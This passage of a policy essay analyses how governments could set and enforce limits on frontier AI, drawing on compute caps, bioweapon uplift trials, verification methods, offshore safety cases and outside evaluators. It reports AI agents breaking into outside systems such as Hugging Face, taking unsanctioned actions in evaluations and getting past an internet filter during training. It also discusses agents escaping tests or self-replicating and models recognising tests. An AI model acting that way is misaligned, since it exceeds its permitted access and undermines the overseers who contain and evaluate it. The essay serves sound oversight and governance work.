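Some legislators want to go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. A company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

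These penalties make the definition of superintelligence important. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". A summary of the bill cited in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* instead refers to AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

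A model that merely matched people at a wide range of office work would be illegal under the summary but perhaps legal under the press release. Neither version specifies which people the model must match, or on which tasks. The part about destroying humanity is even harder to apply, because no one can safely test whether a model could do it.

The new department, which would monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, would probably have to write the working limits itself. The bill also has little chance of becoming law soon. In the same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

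### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

Governments have already adopted many narrower prohibitions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI as of July 30, 2026, in binding laws, guidance, strategies and bills that had not passed. The paper covers places including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and Brazil, but not the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.

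Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, and about half name some means of detecting a breach. Only a fifth of the prohibitions on capabilities are binding, and two fifths name a means of detection. None of the 127 defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

More than half of the 127 prohibitions include nothing about who would notice a breach. Most of the others rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only about eight name another monitor. Absolute bans are the worst in this respect, with 27 of 39 including no means of detection. Schwab and colleagues explain that many of these bans appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or a company's concern for its reputation.

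Only one prohibition covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities. Other laws already forbid making a biological weapon, with or without AI, but they mainly apply to the person who makes the weapon, not to the company whose model that person used.

The survey is a working draft that counts an article of EU law and a line in an ethics charter equally. It also excludes national security law, where governments may have placed some relevant bans. Even so, a legislature that wanted a capability limit would find no working one to copy in these jurisdictions and would have to write its own.

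### A limit on help with biological weapons

Suppose a legislature adopted this limit:

*No developer may release a model that at least doubles the share of untrained people who can complete the laboratory steps for making a virus, compared with untrained people who have only the internet.*

Researchers could test this with a randomised trial that uses harmless materials. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026. They studied 153 novices, some of whom could use mid-2025 AI models while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the whole series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) of the others.

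Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

Whether these models would have crossed the line depends on who has to prove it. A rough calculation from the interval gives about a 13 percent chance that the true figure is above 2, so the regulator couldn't prove that success had doubled, and the developer couldn't prove that it hadn't. The developer could therefore release the models if the burden of proof fell on the regulator, but not if it fell on the developer.

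Developers also have a reason to pay for large trials if they must prove their models safe, whereas they benefit from small, inconclusive ones if models are presumed safe until proven dangerous. Researchers would need about 640 people, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent in the share who finish.

The result would have been clearer with a more permissive limit. The whole interval lies below 3, so the trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not triple novices' success at a typical task. But a regulator shouldn't choose a limit because it is easy to test, and a model that made success 2.5 times as likely might already be too dangerous.

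Even a perfect trial would measure only part of the danger. Terrorists might recruit a biology graduate, who could benefit from AI more or less than a novice does. Trials also take months, and by February 2026 developers had released newer models than the ones in this trial. A written exam would be faster, but a model can answer questions about laboratory work without making a novice better at doing it. Perhaps for such reasons, lawmakers seldom ask for trials like this one. Only two of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues surveyed include tests of how much a model helps people.

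### A limit on break-ins

A ban on unauthorised access is easier to write:

*A developer must not allow an AI agent that it operates to enter a computer system without the owner's permission.*

An AI agent breaks this red line if it gets into a system without the owner's permission. Courts already decide whether human hackers have done this. The wording also improves on the White House accord's ban on access in "unintended ways", because an outsider can ask the owner about permission but can't easily establish what a developer intended.

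Some cases would be disputed, such as an agent using a password that somebody had posted publicly or copying pages from a website whose terms forbid it. The wording also leaves out agents that customers operate. But these are ordinary legal problems, and the ban would clearly cover break-ins like the attack on Hugging Face.

The difficulty in enforcing such a ban is detecting violations in time. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI took a week after that attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, and it later acknowledged that its system had also accessed four other services. The ban would need to cover government testers as well as developers. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people, as Schwab and colleagues report.

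Late discovery is tolerable if people can repair the damage. The victim closes the security gap, the developer pays, and both learn from the incident. Late discovery would be much less tolerable if the agent had shut down a hospital network or copied itself to computers outside the developer's control.

A legislature could therefore add a limit that applies earlier:

*Nobody may test an AI agent's hacking abilities on a machine that has any connection to the internet.*

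An inspector could check that the machine had no internet connection before the test began, just as a pipeline inspector can check the pressure before a pipe bursts. The limit needs to cover any connection, even a filtered one, because an agent in training at OpenAI got past an internet filter in September 2026. A machine with no cable or wireless link is harder to escape from. But the limit would stop some useful research, since tests without the internet are less realistic, and it wouldn't cover agents that break into something while doing ordinary work online.

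### A limit on AI that builds AI

Field and colleagues found that 20 of the 25 researchers they interviewed considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, faster than people can understand or control.

It is hard to define the point at which AI systems begin to automate AI research. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers discussed systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A ban on those systems would cover the coding assistants that developers already use. Field and colleagues also quote, but do not adopt, a narrower definition that covers systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Much of the danger might already be present by the time a system could do that.

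A legislature might try to measure how much of the work AI does, and set the line at 90 percent of a company's code. If coding took up half of the researchers' time and AI removed 90 percent of that, 100 hours of work would take 55 hours, so research would be only about 1.8 times as fast. Another company might write more of its code by hand but let AI choose the experiments, and be closer to the danger.

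The Beijing statement relies on human approval instead. In legal wording, that could become:

*No AI system may start a training run for a frontier model unless a named employee has approved the run.*

An inspector could compare the approvals with the computer logs. But if an employee approved 500 runs in an eight-hour day, they would have less than a minute for each. The company would comply even though AI did nearly all the research. The legislature could require the employee to understand each run, but then the inspector would have to judge how well the employee understood it, and the limit would no longer be a bright line.

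Some interviewees raised this specification problem, in which a red line that is made concrete no longer matches the danger it was meant to prevent. They also worried about timing. One researcher at a leading company thought AI might reach a chosen threshold and doing so would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", so the ban would have blocked progress for nothing. Another thought it would be a nightmare to verify that companies were following the rules.

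The sample included seven current and four former researchers at leading AI companies, nine academics, and five people from other companies or non-profits. Current employees may have a professional interest in avoiding limits, but they also know the most about the work. Almost all participants favoured transparency, but only five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", which need not be a ban. If crossing a threshold leads to an inspection instead of a prison sentence, its vagueness does less harm.

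### Capping the computing power used in training

Computing power is much easier to define, and a developer can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just below California's threshold.

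Outsiders might also notice a large training run. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. That many chips, and the electricity they use, are difficult to hide for that long.

However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. After five years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24, and the same 10,000 chips could train it in nine days. A fixed cap would then allow far more capable models than intended. The government could lower the cap every year, but it would have to look for ever smaller training runs, which are easier to hide.

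Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to keep their largest models private and sell distilled versions. A distilled model might have much of the original's ability and still fall below the cap, unless the law also counted the computing used to train the original.

This drift matters less when a law uses computing power only to decide which developers have duties, as laws in California, the EU and South Korea do. If the threshold is somewhat out of date, some companies file unnecessary reports and others don't have to file reports that would be useful. In a prohibition, the same error would ban harmless models or allow dangerous ones.

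### What inspectors could verify

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It considers the use of thousands of chips for several months, so its methods would not detect a small group running a stolen model.

Inspectors would need to do two things: confirm that a company's declared uses of its chips were accurate, and confirm that it had no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to get evidence:

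- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips did;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The technical methods could eventually let inspectors check how much computing a training run used, or whether the model a company released was the one evaluators had tested. Inspectors wouldn't need to see the model itself, which matters because companies and countries won't want to reveal their secrets. But engineers haven't built or properly tested many of these technologies, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until research has advanced substantially. They outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified, which is encouraging, but these solutions are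 still far from a working system. They also warn that verification could leak sensitive information or concentrate power in whoever controls it.

Verification can't correct a badly chosen limit. Inspectors could prove that a model had scored below 50 on a biology test without knowing whether a score of 50 was dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to work out separately whether a technical rule achieves its purpose. For capability limits, that work depends on evaluators, who currently test models under voluntary arrangements and often get days instead of weeks to do it, according to Schwab and colleagues.

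Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews much sooner than methods that need new technology. They may be the best way to detect forbidden research inside a company, which outsiders have little chance of seeing. How well they work depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are to the company. If 50 employees know, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. But if AI has taken over most of the research and only five employees know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Whistleblowers would therefore become less useful as a company came closer to fully automating its research.

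## Combining process duties, fixed limits and outside checks

The National Academies found that safety regulators in hazardous industries often combine management duties with narrower rules about particular dangers. Britain's regime for offshore oil and gas does this, and also requires each operator to convince a regulator to let it operate.

### Britain's offshore safety cases

In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The official inquiry recommended that Britain replace its detailed rules with a system that made operators responsible for analysing and controlling their own risks. Operators must now write a safety case for each installation.

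According to the National Academies, the safety case must show that the operator used sound, systematic methods to find every hazard that could cause a major accident and to choose controls for each one. The operator must consult the workers' safety representatives while writing it. Most safety cases are several hundred pages long. The law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" rather than below a numerical limit. This broadly means that the operator must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the safety it would bring is worth.

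The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a government regulator, must accept the safety case before the installation can operate. An operator that then fails to follow its safety case breaches the regulations. HSE's inspectors can also order an activity to stop if they think it risks serious injury.

More specific rules sit beneath the safety case. Some are fixed, such as the minimum number of escape routes and the maximum length of a shift. Others are defaults, which an operator that knows a better arrangement may depart from if it can justify the alternative. For example, an official code calls for enough places in enclosed survival craft for 150 percent of the people on board. On a platform with 100 people, an inspector can check this by counting 150 places.

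HSE's offshore division had about 125 staff for about 320 installations. It reviewed around 100 safety cases a year and billed operators for the time. In 2015 its inspections and investigations found more than 750 compliance problems, but it issued only 35 enforcement notices because it settled most problems in other ways. So few notices could mean that cooperation works or that the regulator is lenient, and outsiders can't easily tell which because the safety cases are confidential.

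Officials, companies and unions told the National Academies that the British and Norwegian regimes had reduced the risk of major accidents, but acknowledged that this was hard to measure. Norway's regulator estimates that the risk there fell by about half in a decade. It bases this on a weighted index of incidents such as gas leaks and fires, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those incidents are linked to disasters.

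An AI regulator could copy the legal structure of HSE's safety case regime more easily than HSE's expertise. HSE's engineers can compare a safety case with established standards for wells and fire protection, but AI has few such standards.

### Five ways to check a process

Acceptance by a regulator is one of several ways to give a process-based rule practical effect, and each addresses a different failure.

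| Check | Failure it addresses | Expertise it needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent audit** | The firm doesn't follow its own plan | Auditors who can compare records with practice, and specialists if they must also judge the plan |
| **Embedded evaluators** | The firm chooses what outsiders see | Researchers who could do the firm's risk assessments themselves |
| **Incident reporting** | Firms keep warning signs to themselves | Investigators who can trace causes and notice patterns across firms |
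| **Whistleblower protection** | Managers hide or ignore a danger that staff know about | Little to receive a complaint, but technical skill to investigate it |
| **Proof before proceeding** | The firm goes ahead because nobody can prove the danger | Specialists who can find the holes in the firm's argument |

The US offshore regulator at first let operators audit their own safety management systems. It found that they were more interested in documenting the systems than in applying them, and tended to adopt standard programmes instead of designing ones to suit their facilities. It then required outside auditors, but lacked the capability to accredit them, so it gave that job to an arm of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. AI regulators could also end up relying on the industry for outside checks, because many of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer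 have worked for one.

Norway's regulator places its specialists in the operators' onshore offices, where they meet the operators' staff regularly. The specialists can see decisions while there is still time to change them. But they also offer engineering advice, so they may later have to judge a plan they helped write.

Incident reports are more useful if firms have no reason to hide mistakes. Reporting to the US offshore near-miss system, for example, is confidential. It is also voluntary, so a firm can choose not to report. A regulator could require reports of serious incidents and keep a confidential channel for smaller ones.

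Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit would miss, but only if they recognise the danger and have somebody to tell. Some of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the alarming 737 MAX simulator test, but apparently nobody told the aviation regulator.

A duty to prove safety puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive test is a reason to delay release. It is the only one of the five checks that stops a developer by itself, because the others produce information that somebody still has to act on. People who write safety cases are known to look for reassuring evidence, so the regulator needs staff whose job is to attack the argument.

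### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

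This combination mainly addresses selective disclosure. Anthropic's published reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Brittney Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

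Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Caution is reasonable because details about pathogens could help an attacker, but this is also the kind of risk where a developer's interests may differ most from the public's.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says that its evaluators must own no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't replace them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that developers have given less access than they promised,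 partly to protect trade secrets.

METR can't stop a release either. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that the pledge lets other people verify what Anthropic does but doesn't commit the company to slowing down. A damning public report might still slow it down, particularly if customers or legislators read it.

### Private regulators

Dean Ball would have private bodies do the checking, with the government authorising and overseeing them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by one of these bodies. In return, they would get protection from tort liability (the duty to pay for harm) when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete, each with its own methods. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*,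 Ball argues that a single licensing agency could not cover such a wide range of risks and would concentrate too much power.

California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a similar arrangement. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify models, and a developer could use its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Protection from lawsuits is a weak incentive where the potential harm is greatest, because a developer can't lose more than it owns, however much harm its model causes (the judgment-proof problem). The protection could also remove a reason to be more careful than the certifier requires. Amodei takes the opposite position to Ball's in a passage from his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that complying with AI regulation should not shield a company from liability.

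Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a compulsory version called regulatory markets. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that the government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would turn the outcome into tests and technical requirements. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators and meet its requirements. Hadfield hopes competition for this work would attract investment in better ways of testing AI.

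Hadfield expects private regulators to resist pressure from their customers because the government could take away their licences. Whether they do depends on how likely the government is to notice a lenient regulator. Suppose six developers are split evenly among three private regulators, and each developer pays its regulator $10 million a year. A strict regulator that loses one of its two customers to a rival earns $100 million over ten years. A lenient one that keeps both, but has a 5 percent chance each year of being caught and losing its licence, earns about $160 million on average. The annual chance of being caught would have to be about 17 percent before leniency earned no more than strictness.

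For common harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars, the government could do this by comparing accident rates. For catastrophes, the strict regulator would have a clean record, and the lenient one probably would too. The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was meant to supply. It could also assign regulators to developers, but this would weaken the competition for customers that Hadfield's proposal depends on.

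### Who can say no?

| Design | Who pays and picks the checker? | Who can say no? |
|---|---|---|
| **British offshore safety case** | Operator pays; government supplies the checker | HSE |
| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | Anthropic picks; evaluators must not depend on it financially | Anthropic |
| **Ball's private governance; SB 813 as introduced** | Developer picks from authorised bodies | Certifier can refuse a certificate, but the developer may still release |
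| **Hadfield's regulatory markets** | Developer pays, and picks from licensed regulators | Private regulator, under government oversight |
| **Hadfield's registration of models** | Nobody; government reads the developer's disclosures | Government |

The British example suggests that who picks the checker matters more than who pays it. Offshore operators pay for the time HSE spends on them, but they can't hire a more lenient regulator.

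Registration, another of Hadfield's proposals, would let the government restrict a model without first deciding what counts as safe. A developer would confidentially tell the government how it trained a model, what tests it ran and what dangers it knew of. Commercial customers could use only registered models, so the government could halt most sales of a model by suspending its registration. The government could not recall a model whose weights the developer had already published, or easily stop the developer from using a model internally.

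The US government has already shown that it can shut down a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreigner, and Anthropic turned them off for everyone. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that public access to one of them returned after 18 days, and that Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. He wants Congress to create a review agency with more proportionate powers. Later in June, Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Published limits would help by telling developers in advance what leads to a refusal.

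In June, Amodei also called for compulsory third-party testing and an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or withdraw AI models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The 737 MAX shows that such an agency needs both the legal power to reject a manufacturer's analysis and staff who can challenge it. Amodei's (2026) outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* adds "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, so the outline combines process duties and outside checks with at least one kind of limit.

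In September, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training. This timing would help with dangers that arise before release, such as agents that escape from a test. But the model would not exist yet, so the developer would have to rely on forecasts of its abilities and on the strength of its containment. As with an oil platform, someone outside the company would need to review the safety case and be able to reject it.

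In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the critics' third premise, that a regulator can't tell a good process from a good document, is too pessimistic. But an authority would still need to act on any breach an auditor found.

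*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) assigns more of the work to the government. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and say which safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the levels, which seems optimistic because researchers can't yet agree on how to measure the hazards. Independent examiners inside the companies would verify the safeguards.

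### Using process duties to find the limits

A government that doesn't know where to set a limit could use process-based rules to find out. If five developers test their models' biological knowledge in five different ways, a regulator would learn little by comparing the results. The regulator could first require one common test for every large model, including models the developers don't release. It could then order trials in which novices use some of these models to work with harmless materials. If novices did no better with models that scored below 60 but much better with models that scored above it, the regulator would have evidence for setting a limit there.

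Hadfield expects registration to work in a similar way, by building up the government's expertise until it can write more substantive rules.

This can go wrong even without a disaster. Developers who expect bad test results to bring new limits have a reason to avoid finding such results, so the regulator should choose the tests and decide when to run them. Test scores may also be too weakly connected to real danger to support a limit, as the National Academies warned about near misses. A limit based on this year's models may not suit next year's, especially if the newer models can recognise the test.

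### When the first serious event is the catastrophe

Offshore regulators learned from disasters. Norway changed its regime after the *Alexander L. Kielland* platform capsized in 1980, and Britain did so after Piper Alpha. The US regulator proposed requiring safety management systems offshore several years before the Deepwater Horizon explosion of April 2010, but finalized the requirement only six months after it. These accidents were terrible, but governments were still able to improve the rules afterward.

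The same sequence is much riskier if a single event could kill millions. Suppose a regulator needs to study three serious incidents before it knows where to set a limit. If each incident has a 1 percent chance of being a catastrophe on that scale, the regulator has a 97 percent chance of getting through all three without one. If each has a 20 percent chance, that falls to 51 percent.

The right order therefore depends on the hazard. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026 without causing a catastrophe, so regulators have had some chance to learn from experience about that danger. There might be no such warning before a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. For that hazard, a legislature could set a provisional outer limit before it has good evidence and leave developers some discretion below it, much like the capped discretion that did best in the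 delegation example.

A provisional limit will probably be set at the wrong level, so the law needs a way to change it. If the limit stayed until trials designed by the regulator supported a higher one, a developer that believed its model was safe would have a reason to fund those trials. Developers would have little reason to pay for research if the limit expired on a fixed date, because they could wait for that date.
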